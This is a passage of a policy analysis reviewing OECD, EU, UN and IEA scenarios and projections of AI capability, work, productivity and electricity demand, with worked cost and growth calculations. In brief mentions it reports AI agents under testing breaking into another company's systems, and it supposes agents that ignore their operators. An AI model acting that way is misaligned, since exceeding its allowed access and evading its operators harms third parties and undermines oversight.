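Hobbs and colleagues kept all four scenarios mainly because they did not think the evidence was strong enough to rule any of them out, and because the experts had little confidence in their own predictions. Some experts considered superintelligence plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

Whether "plausible" is enough to act on depends on what the action costs. Suppose that a ministry could spend €20 million now to prepare its services for AI agents that do months of work alone. If such agents arrived and the ministry was not ready, it would lose €200 million. Ignoring everything else, preparation is worthwhile if

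p × 200 > 20

where p is the probability that the agents arrive, so p must be above 10%. A scenario can be plausible at 3% or at 40%, and the ministry should prepare in only one of those cases. If preparation cost €1 million, the threshold would be 0.5%, and almost anything that deserves to be called plausible would pass. The OECD's approach works well for cheap precautions against large losses. It gives much less help with expensive ones, such as rebuilding a school system.

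When Hobbs and colleagues asked the experts what they expected in 2030, the answers matched the scenarios of slower and continued progress, which gives a rough weighting of the four scenarios. This is probably the most useful finding for a ministry that can plan for only one or two futures, but the executive summary mentions only that the experts' views agreed with the overall assessment. The experts' expectations turned out to be too cautious for software and mathematics.

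The wide range did have an advantage, because a ministry that had taken the accelerating scenario seriously would have had at least an outline of a plan by the end of 2026, while one that had planned only for the experts' central expectation would have been badly prepared. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* takes a similar approach, with five scenarios in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off, but none in which it has stalled completely. Its scenarios also differ in things such as job losses and cooperation between countries, so a ministry of labour could use them more directly than the OECD's, which cover only what AI can do.

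The OECD's scenarios would be more useful with signposts, meaning results that officials could use to judge which future is approaching. The task-length curves could easily serve as signposts. In February 2026, a ministry could have decided to review its plans if METR measured a task length of more than 20 hours before the end of the year, which was more than twice what any of the four scenarios implied. METR has since measured more than 20 hours, so the ministry would now be doing that review. Officials could set a similar trigger for robots or social interaction, but somebody would first have to measure those abilities as regularly as METR measures ability at software tasks.

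## European Union scenarios for work, science and research policy

Scenarios from EU bodies usually differ in politics, trust and public policy, rather than in AI capabilities as the OECD's capability scenarios do. They assume that AI improves in the background without specifying how fast, so a year of fast progress can make their assumptions about AI wrong.

### Crossing two uncertainties

Many scenario writers use a two-axis method. They list the developments that could shape their subject and choose two that are important and hard to predict. Each becomes an axis with two ends, such as high and low. Crossing the axes gives four combinations, and for each one the writers work out how the world got there and what life is like. They or their readers can then test a plan in all four. The OECD's governance scenarios have this form.

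The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and other groups, used the method for AI at work in 2035. The EESC's *The future of AI in the world of work*, which has a 2024 reference number, crosses geopolitical tension with the social acceptance of AI:

| | High acceptance of AI | Low acceptance of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Low geopolitical tension** | Artificial Intelligence for all | AI in spite of us |
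| **High geopolitical tension** | AI for us | AI for the few |

The choice of axes strongly shapes the scenarios. Ten candidate uncertainties would allow 45 different pairs (10 × 9 / 2), each producing four scenarios. A third axis would raise the number of scenarios to eight and a fourth to 16, which is more than most readers can keep apart. An important uncertainty therefore tends to be left off the axes, and in the EESC's scenarios it was how capable AI becomes.

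The four scenarios need not be equally likely, because the two axes, tension and acceptance of AI, are connected. In "AI for the few", Europeans distrust AI because China and Russia use it to destabilise Europe. If, for example, tension has a 50% chance of being high and acceptance is low in 70% of those cases, "AI for the few" has a probability of 35% and "AI for us" has a probability of 15%.

### Four futures for work

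In "Artificial Intelligence for all", governments cooperate after the turbulence of the 2020s and adopt minimum global standards influenced by the EU's early rules. Workers help design and audit the AI systems they use. Higher productivity helps pay for pensions in an ageing society, and low-skilled workers gain a lot. However, some of the EU's most talented people leave for India or the United States, many old skills disappear, and governments may need a universal basic income to deal with the instability.

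In the "AI for us" scenario, rival blocs fight trade wars, and defence drives much of AI development, largely with public money. Workers accept AI because employers consult them, train them and share the gains through negotiation. As a result, people work fewer hours for the same income. The remaining work is more tiring because AI has taken the routine tasks and left people with difficult decisions all day. The public tolerates heavy surveillance for the sake of security, and the climate is no longer a priority.

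In "AI in spite of us", countries are at peace with each other but face internal tensions. Large companies dominate governments, which have deregulated the labour market. People with AI skills compete worldwide for good jobs, while many others do manual work or jobs that call for human empathy. Governments use AI to stop unrest before it spreads, and some people leave the mainstream economy for cooperative communities. Companies use AI everywhere and invest massively in it, which doesn't quite fit with the scenario's statement that AI consumes little energy because it "does not develop optimally".

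The EESC does not list policy conclusions, so readers have to draw them from the stories. "AI for the few" is the easiest to work through because each problem leads to the next. Hostile states use AI against Europe, and Europeans come to fear the technology. Governments then spend little on training, and few people ask for any. The EU passes very restrictive rules without involving the people they affect. European companies fall behind and end up with low-technology production. Unemployment rises, and worried employers tighten their control over staff. Workers suspect that the little AI their employers have is used to spy on them, which adds to the distrust that started the process.

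A European government can't do much about the first step, but a comparison with "AI for us", where geopolitical tension is just as high, suggests what it might do about the others. In "AI for us", workers have a right to information about AI at their workplace and take part in designing it, training is widely available, and negotiation decides who gets the gains. This implies that governments should set up these arrangements before a crisis, because employers and unions that already distrust each other will find it much harder to agree on them.

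Policymakers can also use the grid to test a particular law. *The debate on AI and jobs* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Parliament has asked the European Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work. In "AI for us", such a law already exists and is enforced. The directive would add little in "Artificial Intelligence for all", where workers already help audit the systems. It would be most valuable, but also hardest to pass, in "AI in spite of us". In "AI for the few", it might reassure workers, but only if they had helped to write it. Otherwise it would be one more rule imposed from above. The directive would do no serious harm in any of the four scenarios, which is a point in its favour.

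Acceptance is supposed to be a condition that people have to live with, but the EESC always pairs high acceptance with strong social dialogue and good training. The scenarios therefore assume that consultation works and can't be evidence that it does. They also leave out a future in which people happily use AI that harms them, as many do with social media.

The background to "AI for us" also assumes that AI will be capable of taking over routine tasks, while people keep the complex ones. That was a reasonable description of office software when the EESC wrote it, but AI systems can now finish week-long software tasks that are hardly routine. Decision-makers in 2035 may therefore face a different problem from the overwork the scenario describes.

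### Scientists in 2035

In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the European Commission, asked the Commission's chief scientific advisors how science in the EU could take up AI successfully. The part of the answer about the future came from a workshop in Brussels on 26 and 27 October. SAPEA, the consortium of European academies, summarised the 27 participants' discussions in *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). It chose the participants mainly from the academies' nominations, first for scientific excellence and then for a mix of disciplines, countries, genders and career stages.

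Workshop participants used found postcards to come up with nine neglected topics, then grouped these into five themes, with one table for each. The group at each table traced the indirect effects of a change, combined several effects, and presented its picture of 2035 as the cover of a popular science magazine. On the second day, the groups compared these pictures with the present and discussed what would have to happen in between. This method produces more surprises than a two-axis grid, but the results are harder to compare because each group can assume a different kind of AI.

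The participants expected AI to read the literature, help review papers and mentor doctoral students. Datasets might replace publications as the main scientific contribution. Scientists could divide into those who insist on explanations and those who adopt any AI solution that passes a test. The participants also sketched a European institute called BRAIN, modelled partly on the physics laboratory CERN. It would have long and short research stays, a shared computing cloud and a culture in which failure is acceptable.

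SAPEA reports that AI was unlikely to have "genuinely new ideas such as new mathematical theorems" by 2035, and that curiosity and creativity would remain human. This is close to a forecast, and it failed within three years, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. The proof counts against the forecast even though a person had thought of the conjecture, because SAPEA's example was theorems, and a conjecture becomes a theorem when somebody proves it.

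Elsewhere in the same report, one of the stories written at the workshop assumes no such limit on AI's capabilities. In it, robots do all the science in 2035 and publish it in their own journals, while most scientists live on a basic income. A human committee can try a robot for plagiarism and take away its body. So the participants considered much more capable AI, but as entertainment at the end rather than as a case for which the EU might need a policy.

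Several of the proposals are still useful. Tracing where data came from, certifying the datasets used to train AI, and giving researchers across Europe access to computing power would help whether AI is a clever assistant or a better mathematician than its users. The advice to build models for specific scientific purposes is less convincing now, because it relied on the claim that general-purpose models are ineffective. The proposal for research grants lasting decades is harder to judge. It would encourage people to take risks, but nobody knows what work scientists will still be doing in the 2040s.

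### The Commission's report on AI and research

A later study, *The futures of artificial intelligence*, covers the whole research and innovation system. The EU's Publications Office published it on 4 May 2026, but outside institutes wrote it. One of them was Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, whose project page, *The Futures of AI*, lists the European Commission as the client and January to March 2025 as the project dates. The page does not name the Commission department, though the subject suggests the one for research and innovation. The other partners were the Austrian Institute of Technology and three consultancies: Visionary Analytics, 4CF and Technopolis.

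*The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Europe where AI adoption is uneven and held back by fragmented markets, limited access to data, and shortages of skills and investment. Its three scenarios deal with "deep uncertainties about the future pathways of AI development", so they differ partly in AI capability. The report recommends three priorities: acting under uncertainty, becoming more competitive by adopting AI, and shaping a distinct European path.

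The second and third priorities can compete for the same money. Fast adoption mostly means using what American companies sell now, while a distinct path means paying for technology that does not exist yet. The right balance depends on how AI develops, which is a good reason for a report on research policy to treat capability as uncertain. Each year of slow adoption does more harm if current systems keep improving quickly, while a different approach becomes more valuable if they stall.

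At an earlier stage of the project, Commission officials and outside experts wrote five scenarios for 2040 in a short, structured process called a scenario sprint. Kerstin Cuhls, who organised the sprint, explains the scenarios in the interview *What can Europe's AI-future look like?* (Beckert and Cuhls). They differ from the three in the final report.

In the first scenario, Europe takes the lead with new kinds of AI while American and Chinese companies remain stuck with generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In the second, a serious AI accident alarms the public, and Europe's heavy investment in safety pays off over time. In the third, Europe catches up through military spending. In the fourth, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence exist in global networks that partly make their own decisions, and the EU simply connects to them. The fifth is a global "AI winter"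 in which AI systems never stop producing false information, businesses can't rely on them, and the investment bubble bursts.

This range is nearly as wide as the OECD's, but each level of capability comes with its own European outcome. Superintelligence appears only where Europe follows others, never where Europe leads with it or loses access to it. Readers therefore can't tell whether Europe's position depends on the technology or on European policy, and a two-axis grid would have separated the two. Cuhls says that in the superintelligence scenario, it ultimately doesn't matter where the AI comes from. That is hard to accept, because large companies own the systems and profit from them in that scenario, and anyone who depends on such a company has reason to care which country's laws it has to follow.

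The progress of 2026 counts against the winter scenario, though less than it may seem. AI that can prove old conjectures is unlikely to turn out useless. But it completes the week-long software tasks only 50% of the time, which is too unreliable for work such as running a bank's payments. A crash could also come even if the technology works, as it did in the 1840s, when investors in British railways lost fortunes.

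The long delay before the final report matters more. If the dates on Fraunhofer's page cover the scenario work, the report came about 13 months after that work ended. At the doubling times METR has measured, the software tasks that AI can complete would have become about four to ten times as long in that time.

### Outlooks by staff and invited experts

In many EU documents about AI's future, staff read the research and describe where things seem to be heading, without using scenarios. The Joint Research Centre launched its first outlook on generative AI on 13 June 2025, according to the event notice by Güell Paule (2025), *GenAI*. The outlook has more than 70 authors, and staff from twelve Commission departments commented on it. The editors used the Centre's own AI platform to merge the contributions and even out the style.

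*Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025) covers the economy, society, law and fields such as healthcare and education. Its chapter on emerging technology identifies four trends: AI agents, better reasoning, systems that combine text with images and sound, and methods for explaining what an AI system did. The chapter describes AI capability as only increasing, doesn't say how fast, and gives no alternative scenario in case the trends stop or accelerate.

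The outlook was right about the direction, and the legal questions have become more pressing. Abendroth Dias and colleagues ask who is responsible when an AI agent acts independently and something goes wrong. They suggest that the EU may need to rethink its rules on liability, employment and intellectual property. Thirteen months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. An official who had read the outlook would have known to ask who was responsible, but would not have known that the question was urgent.

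A list of trends also gives little idea of which ones matter. The passage on reasoning cites, in one sentence, a research paper on "large concept models" and a company's press release about its "AI Stem Cell" technology. The press release is advertising, but a reader without technical training could easily give it the same weight as the paper, which may or may not turn out to be important.

*What if generative AI is reaching its limits?* (Kemp, 2025), from the European Parliament's technology-assessment panel, STOA, described a dispute over whether generative AI will keep improving. Optimists expect more data and computing power to make it accurate, while pessimists think that progress on its errors is slowing. Kemp leaned towards the pessimists. Generative AI learns statistical patterns, so it can mistake noise for a pattern, fail on unfamiliar material and offer no reliable explanation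 of its answer. He wanted the EU to fund alternatives, such as systems that combine learned patterns with explicit rules of logic, and objected that most Commission programmes, including the €700 million GenAI4EU, promote the use of generative AI instead.

Kemp published this argument in November 2025. Over the following year, AI improved faster than before in mathematics and programming, two of the fields where the predicted limits should have appeared. The recommendation to fund alternatives holds up better than the prediction of limits. OpenAI's computer-checked proof combined a model that makes proposals with explicit rules that verify them, which is fairly close to what Kemp had in mind. Alternatives might also use less energy and be easier to inspect. These are reasons to fund some of them even if generative AI shows no sign of reaching a limit.

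STOA's most recent study on AI is again about science. The panel announced it in May 2025 as a complement to the Commission's work on deploying AI (STOA, 2025), and the researchers presented it to members of Parliament on 9 July 2026. Its coordinator, Julia Priess-Buchheit of Kiel University, calls it "not a single-path forecast" in the European Science-Media Hub's *Shaping the future of open science in Europe* (2026). The study identifies five priority risks. Priess-Buchheit considers unequal access the largest gap, because free access to papers helps little if a researcher lacks the skills and computing infrastructure to check and reuse them.

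The scenarios for this study come from invited experts, including researchers, publishers, funders and journalists. One scenario in *Horizon Scenario Collection*, by Priess Buchheit, Marušić and colleagues, describes peer review in the mid-2030s. Researchers publish their data, code and methods together with a written interpretation. Certified AI systems check the statistics and whether others could reproduce the result, and they publish a report. Human reviewers then judge the interpretation, the ethics and the value to society. Review continues after publication, so authors can correct a paper as the research develops.

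People could be left to judge the interpretation for either of two reasons. The first is that AI does it badly. This has some support for now, because METR found that models in late 2026 were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but it could be out of date long before the mid-2030s. The second is that science should answer to people, in which case better AI is no reason to change the arrangement. The scenario doesn't separate the two reasons, and neither does the principle of keeping a "human in control" in the EESC's work. A parliament that wants such a rule to last should state which reason it relies on.

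Writing for the European Parliament's research service in July 2026, Pape expects AI to transform jobs on a large scale more than destroy them, and reports evidence on both sides. Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms between late 2022 and September 2025, but entry-level hiring was already falling before generative AI arrived. In the EU, hiring has not fallen more steeply in occupations more exposed to AI than in others. Estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI range from 5% to 60%, mainly because they define exposure differently.

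Pape writes that the range of possible developments is broad, and that AI agents could greatly amplify the effects. But much of the briefing's evidence is about tools that help people with tasks, and it dates from 2025 or earlier. The longest forecast, for European regions up to 2040, ranges from marginal gains in employment to an increase of about 14%. The briefing does not describe what would happen if AI could do most office work, although Pape mentions advice to prepare for mass layoffs, for instance with levies on excessive corporate profits.

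### Whether to hold AI capability fixed

| Exercise | Who wrote it | Horizon | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EESC | Advisory committee | 2035 | Background, pace unstated |
| SAPEA | Academies, from a workshop | 2035 | Mostly under a ceiling |
| Beckert and Cuhls | Commission officials and experts | 2040 | Uncertain, tied to Europe's success |
| Mehnert and colleagues | Outside institutes for the Commission | Long term | Uncertain |
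| Abendroth Dias and colleagues | Joint Research Centre staff | None | One direction, no speed |
| Kemp | Parliament staff | None | The main question |
| Priess Buchheit and colleagues | Experts invited for STOA | Mid-2030s | Background |
| Pape | Parliament staff | Up to 2040 | Mostly background |

The organisers have good reason to leave AI capability in the background. A trade unionist knows how staff react when an employer installs monitoring software, and an employers' representative knows why a small company puts off buying it. Neither has special knowledge of when AI will be able to do a month of work alone. If asked to guess, they would probably repeat what they had read in the newspapers, and the discussion would drift away from what they know. The same reasoning applies to the EU Policy Lab's *Futures of EU Democracy* (2026), a Joint Research Centre study based on participatory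 work, where AI is one of several influences on how people take part in politics.

The effect of AI on work also depends on adoption, not only on capability. Pape cites figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that almost 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, with rates of 55% among large enterprises and 17% among small ones. A better model has little effect on a company that doesn't use AI, at least until its competitors start using it. Slow adoption gives institutions some time, and the EESC's members are experts on adoption.

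However, an exercise that doesn't discuss capability still assumes some level of it, and the level can determine the advice. Training is the clearest example, because nearly every EU exercise recommends it. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, wrote four AI-driven scenarios for adult learning in 2040 and concluded that Europe needs to combine learning in institutions, at work and alone in all of them. Suppose that a course costs €12,000, including lost pay, and raises a worker's earnings by €3,000 a year for as long as the skill is in demand. After T years the worker has gained

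3,000 × T − 12,000

euros, which is positive only if T is more than four. If AI takes over the skill after three years, the worker has lost €3,000. Training can therefore look right in all four corners of the EESC's grid and still be a mistake in any of them. Courses in subjects that AI changes slowly would be safer, but to choose those somebody has to say what AI will change slowly.

Better-qualified participants would not necessarily solve this. SAPEA's workshop included Dirk Hovy, who studies how computers process language, and Marc Mézard, a physicist who has worked on neural network theory. They may have disagreed with the remark about theorems, since the Chatham House Rule conceals who said what, but the summary still included the ceiling. Other experts were also too cautious, including those the OECD interviewed two years later. The workshop had no second assumption to compare with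 the first.

Some researchers outside the EU institutions have made the pace of AI progress an axis of their scenarios. *Through the silicon crystal ball* (Kyosovska and Crichton Miller, 2026) uses two grids of four scenarios each, which gives 16 possible combinations. The first grid covers global governance and whether markets or governments drive research. The second covers whether AI improves exponentially or logarithmically, and whether it automates tasks or helps the people who do them. Exponential improvement multiplies by the same factor in each period, while logarithmic improvement keeps slowing down. In one combination, AI improves exponentially and automates tasks on a large scale, so many workers lose their jobs even though countries have agreed on safety standards. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the Commission's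 president should order a separate report on preparing for human-level AI.

The EESC could get much of the benefit with less work by borrowing its assumptions about AI instead of making its own forecasts. Its members could read "AI for us" twice, once assuming the OECD's slower progress and once assuming accelerating progress. The story is consistent with slower progress, because employers would still need their staff and unions could bargain for shorter hours at the same pay. If progress accelerated, a strike might hardly interrupt production, and unions would have much less to bargain with. Workers would then need to get a share of the gains some other way, such as through taxes or a basic income. EESC members would know better than most AI researchers what a union can still achieve when employers don't need its workers.

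The appliedAI Institute, which also isn't an EU body, publishes projections for European decision-makers that would suit this purpose. They present three perspectives that differ only in how fast AI capabilities advance, cover 36 months and include triggers for an update. Three years is too short for planning an education system, but a committee could keep its own scenarios for 2035 and reread them whenever one of those triggers occurs.

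## Economic and energy projections from models

In a model-based projection, researchers assign numbers to their assumptions and use equations to calculate a result. If they assume that AI makes workers more productive, they have to specify how much more productive, in which jobs and by when, whereas a narrative scenario can leave out these details. A reader who rejects one of the assumptions can replace it and see how much the result changes, which isn't possible with a narrative scenario.

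The result holds only if the assumptions do, so it is not a forecast. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Meets Trade* that they want to assess what AI could add to incomes under different assumptions, not to predict income growth. They give no probabilities for their cases.

### From a single task to a whole economy

The OECD's main projection covers the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 30 June 2025) estimates how much AI would add to labour productivity, or output per worker, over ten years. It adapts a method by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu.

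Filippucci and colleagues start their calculation by assuming that AI raises productivity by 30% on every task it can help with. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, lists seven studies that support this figure, with gains from 15% in customer service to 56% in coding. The average is 37%, or 31% without the three coding studies. All the experiments took place between 2020 and 2023, so they tested much weaker AI than firms can buy now.

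The 30% figure is also cautious because a percentage cut in task time understates the gain in output. If AI cuts the time for a task by 40%, a worker can complete 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67 times as many in the same period, a gain of 67%. Converting every study in this way raises the average to 57%, or 41% excluding coding. However, researchers may have chosen tasks that suit AI, so a firm that introduces it across all its work could gain less.

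The next input is exposure, the share of tasks that AI can speed up. Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues had people rate tasks from a US database of occupations. A task counts as exposed if AI makes it at least 50% faster. One estimate covers the language models of 2023 alone, and a higher one adds software built on them. Depending on the estimate, 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and computing, compared with about 10% to 30% in agriculture, mining and construction.

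The third input is adoption. Filippucci and colleagues count only firms that use AI regularly in their core business. They assume that adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, as it did with earlier technologies. The slow case follows electricity, the medium one computers and the internet, and the fast one mobile phones. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding increases in US adoption as 23, 40 and 60 percentage points over the decade.

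For each sector i, the productivity gain over ten years is the gain per task times the share of tasks exposed times the rise in adoption:

gᵢ = π × Eᵢ × A

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a given amount of labour and capital together. To get a figure for the whole economy, the economists weight each sector by its share of output, sᵢ, and add a correction, B:

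G = Σ (sᵢ × gᵢ) + B

The correction is for the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose that law firms make up a quarter of an economy and hospitals the rest, that people want the two services in fixed proportions, and that AI doubles productivity in law firms only. The weighted sum gives a gain of 25%. But people don't want twice as much legal advice without more medical care, so some workers have to move from law firms to hospitals. Total output then rises by 1 / (0.125 + 0.75) − 1, or 14%. If workers can't move, hospitals produce no more than before and the gain is zero.

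Real demand is more flexible than this, but the effect still occurs. Slides by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), also titled *Miracle or Myth*, show that TFP in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

### Reworking the American result

The earlier US study on which the G7 projections build, Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), put AI's contribution to annual TFP growth at 0.25 percentage points with slow adoption and 0.6 points with medium adoption and the higher exposure estimate. These results imply a value for American exposure. A gain of 0.25 points a year comes to about 2.5% over the decade, so

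0.30 × E × 0.23 = 0.025

and E is about 0.36. The same calculation for the higher result gives 0.50. These values also absorb the Baumol effect and any savings that firms pass on to their customers, so they are only approximate. They do fall within the ranges in *AI Meets Trade*, where exposure across OECD and G20 countries runs from 20% to 40% on the lower estimate and from just over 30% to 60% on the higher one.

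Labour productivity rises by about 1.5 times as much as TFP in these studies. In standard growth models the difference arises because firms invest in more equipment when it becomes more productive. The annual gain in percentage points is therefore

1.5 × 0.30 × E × A × 10

where the 10 converts a fraction per decade into percentage points per year.

| United States | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
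| Gain per exposed task | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Exposure (implied) | 36% | 50% | 50% |
| Rise in adoption, percentage points | 23 | 40 | 60 |
| Annual labour productivity gain, reworked | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Published result | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The fast case provides an independent check, because its published result was not used to calculate the exposure. In that case, output per worker after ten years would be about 14% higher than without AI. In the slow case, it would be about 4% higher.

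The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error of 10% in any of them changes the result by 10%. Most of the range comes from adoption, which rises 2.6-fold between the slow and fast cases, while exposure rises only 1.4-fold. The gain per task stays at 30% in every case. Raising it to the converted average of 41% would lift the fast result from 1.35 to about 1.8 points, so the published range understates the uncertainty.

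Stated assumptions also make it easier to see why estimates differ. Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* was only about 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Exposure multiplied by adoption gives the share of all tasks on which AI helps by the end of the decade. This share is 8% in the OECD's slow case and 30% in its fast one, while Acemoglu put it at about 5% and assumed a smaller saving on each task. An official choosing between the estimates can start by asking which share looks more realistic.

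### Differences between countries

Italy and Japan gain 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year in the G7 study. The sectors most exposed to AI make up about 15% of their economies, compared with a quarter of the US economy, and AI adoption is slower in both countries.

*AI Meets Trade* extends the method to all OECD and G20 countries and adds international trade. In its central case, AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points. If one country adopts no AI while all the others do, it still benefits from cheaper imports but loses export revenue to more productive competitors. Relying on other countries' AI is therefore a poor strategy, particularly for countries that export services such as finance.

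The data are much weaker outside the rich countries. For India, predictions from factors such as digital infrastructure and skills give a current adoption rate of 0.04%, while surveys that put India well ahead of the United States imply about 9.3%. Filippucci and colleagues calculate both cases, but one starting value is more than 200 times the other. For the poorest countries, Chaar and colleagues mostly discuss obstacles instead of calculating gains. In 2023 only 47% of people in low-income countries had access to electricity, so the American adoption curve for mobile phones would be a poor guide to how firms there will adopt AI.

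### Futures that the formula rules out

If AI could help with every task in the economy and every firm adopted it within ten years, exposure and adoption would both be 1. The formula would then give a TFP gain of 30%, or about 3 points a year, and labour productivity would gain at most 4.5 points a year. The model can't produce faster growth unless the gain per task is set higher. The 30% is based on a person working faster with AI and doesn't account for AI that does the whole job alone, at any hour and in thousands of copies.

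The model also leaves out AI that automates research. It includes AI that helps firms produce goods and services, but not AI that increases the rate of discovery. If TFP would otherwise grow by 1% a year and AI doubled the pace of innovation behind that growth, the extra point would exceed the fast case's entire TFP gain of 0.9 points and could continue after the ten years were over. According to the slides, long-run growth depends critically on whether AI boosts innovation. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) still gives 0.9 points as the upper end for the United States.

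It is reasonable to leave out AI's effect on research. Experiments can measure how much faster a consultant writes a report, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how AI changes discovery across an economy, so any number would be close to a guess. However, the OECD's capability scenarios treat AI that speeds up its own development as plausible by 2030, so AI's effect could exceed 1.3 points.

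*AI Meets Trade* also holds the share of people in work constant, so its results can't show mass unemployment. Its formula spreads the final gain evenly over ten years, although firms may become less productive while they retrain staff and reorganise, and recover only later. This makes the results less useful for preparing a budget for 2028. The paper mentions cyberattacks and manipulative algorithms as possible losses but doesn't subtract them, which tilts the results towards benefits.

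### Early data on adoption and productivity

Adoption so far fits the fast case better. In both the EU and the United States, the share of businesses using AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that if adoption continued along such a curve, it would reach about 60% in ten years.

The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) gives a much higher figure for American adoption, around 78% in November 2025. This is above the fast case's level for 2034, but the two are not directly comparable. The 78% weights firms by their number of employees, so large companies count for more, and the projections count only regular use in core business, which is much less common than use of any kind. In 2024 about 14% of European firms used AI in some way, but only 3% used it in their core operations.

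American labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2024, more than twice its average for 2010–19, and by 1.7% in 2025, though the 2025 figure is preliminary and uncertain. The OECD describes the recent figures as possible "early, tentative signals" of AI's effect.

American productivity also grew by 2.3% a year between 2000 and 2007, before generative AI. In the EU, growth jumped from 0.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025, a change about as large as AI's full annual effect in the fast American case. If growth typically varies by one point from year to year for other reasons, the average over n years has a standard error of 1/√n points. The slow and fast cases differ by 0.9 points, so it would take about five years to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. It could take longer, since much of the gain comes late in the decade under the adoption curve.

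Data from individual firms allow a more direct test. The OECD cites a survey of 12,000 firms in 27 EU countries, which found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% in the short run. For a firm that has adopted AI, A equals 1, and the formula gives a gain of 0.30 × 0.36, or about 11%, before any extra investment. The other two thirds of the predicted gain may come as firms learn to use AI on more tasks. If it doesn't, the assumed gain per task is too high for ordinary businesses, regardless of the experimental results.

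### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA) applies a similar approach to energy. OECD countries set it up in 1974, after the oil crisis, as an autonomous agency within the OECD framework. It has its own governing board, so its projections are separate from those of the OECD secretariat.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its report *Energy and AI* in April 2025. In its Base Case, data centres use around 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, just under 3% of the world total, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. They used 415 TWh in 2024, not all of it for AI. The agency also modelled three alternatives, summarised in the newsletter article *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*. Firms and consumers adopt AI faster in the Lift-Off case, computing needs less electricity in the High Efficiency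 case, and adoption slows or bottlenecks delay construction in the Headwinds case.

Projections of data centres' electricity use in 2035 range from 700 to 1,700 TWh. The 1,000 TWh gap is larger than their total use in 2030 in the Base Case. This is a serious problem for planners. A company can open a data centre in two to three years, but power stations and grids usually take longer, so someone has to commit money to them before knowing which case is closest.

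The Base Case requires growth of about 15% a year. Actual demand rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, so reaching 945 TWh now requires growth of about 14% a year. Investment by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected it to grow by another 75% in 2026. Even so, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA considers the more aggressive near-term cases less likely than before because of supply chain bottlenecks, but sees more room for higher demand after 2030.

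This projection has held up much better than the OECD's capability scenarios, which AI overtook in software within about a year. Electricity demand depends on buildings, chips and grid connections, and a better model doesn't make any of these available sooner. Efficiency gains also offset part of the growth in use. That could change as AI agents spread, since running them uses much more energy than a short exchange with a chatbot.

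According to a preliminary calculation in *AI Meets Trade*, the IEA's electricity projections broadly match what the AI adoption assumed in the productivity projections would require. However, the productivity model has no limit on energy, so a power shortage in the model would not slow adoption.

### The UN's market projection

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) projected in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that the global AI market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 38% a year.

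UNCTAD compiled these figures from market-research estimates rather than from its own economic model. They measure sales of AI, which do not always track its benefits. *AI Meets Trade* cites evidence that the quality-adjusted price of AI models fell by about 80% in two years. If a hospital pays a fifth as much for the same diagnostic system, the market shrinks but the patients are no worse off. Sales can also grow with little benefit, as when a company spends millions on AI that its staff hardly use.

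UNCTAD's $4.8 trillion therefore can't be added to the OECD's productivity gains or compared with them directly. It is also much harder to check. A reader who doubts the OECD's 30% can replace it with 15% and get half the gain, but UNCTAD's figure comes with no similar formula.

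## The UN Scientific Panel's assessment of the evidence

Scientific assessors read published studies, judge how strong the evidence is and record where researchers disagree. A scenario writer can simply describe a future in which AI agents ignore their operators, but an assessor has to ask which experiments have found agents doing so, how good those experiments were and who disputes them. Readers can therefore check an assessment against its sources, which they can't do with a scenario. The drawback is that assessors have no studies of future events to draw on.

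The UN gave this task to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which documents scientific consensus and disagreement and leaves recommendations to others. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio defended this division when the Panel launched its first report, according to a United Nations transcript. He argued that scientists deal with truth and politicians with preferences, and that mixing the two distorts the truth.

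### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair and a Nobel Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, told reporters the members wrote it in about a month and a half. The report's figures run to May, which she said already felt "like a while ago".

The report covers seven domains:

1. AI science and where it is heading
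2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. The economy
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, individual autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

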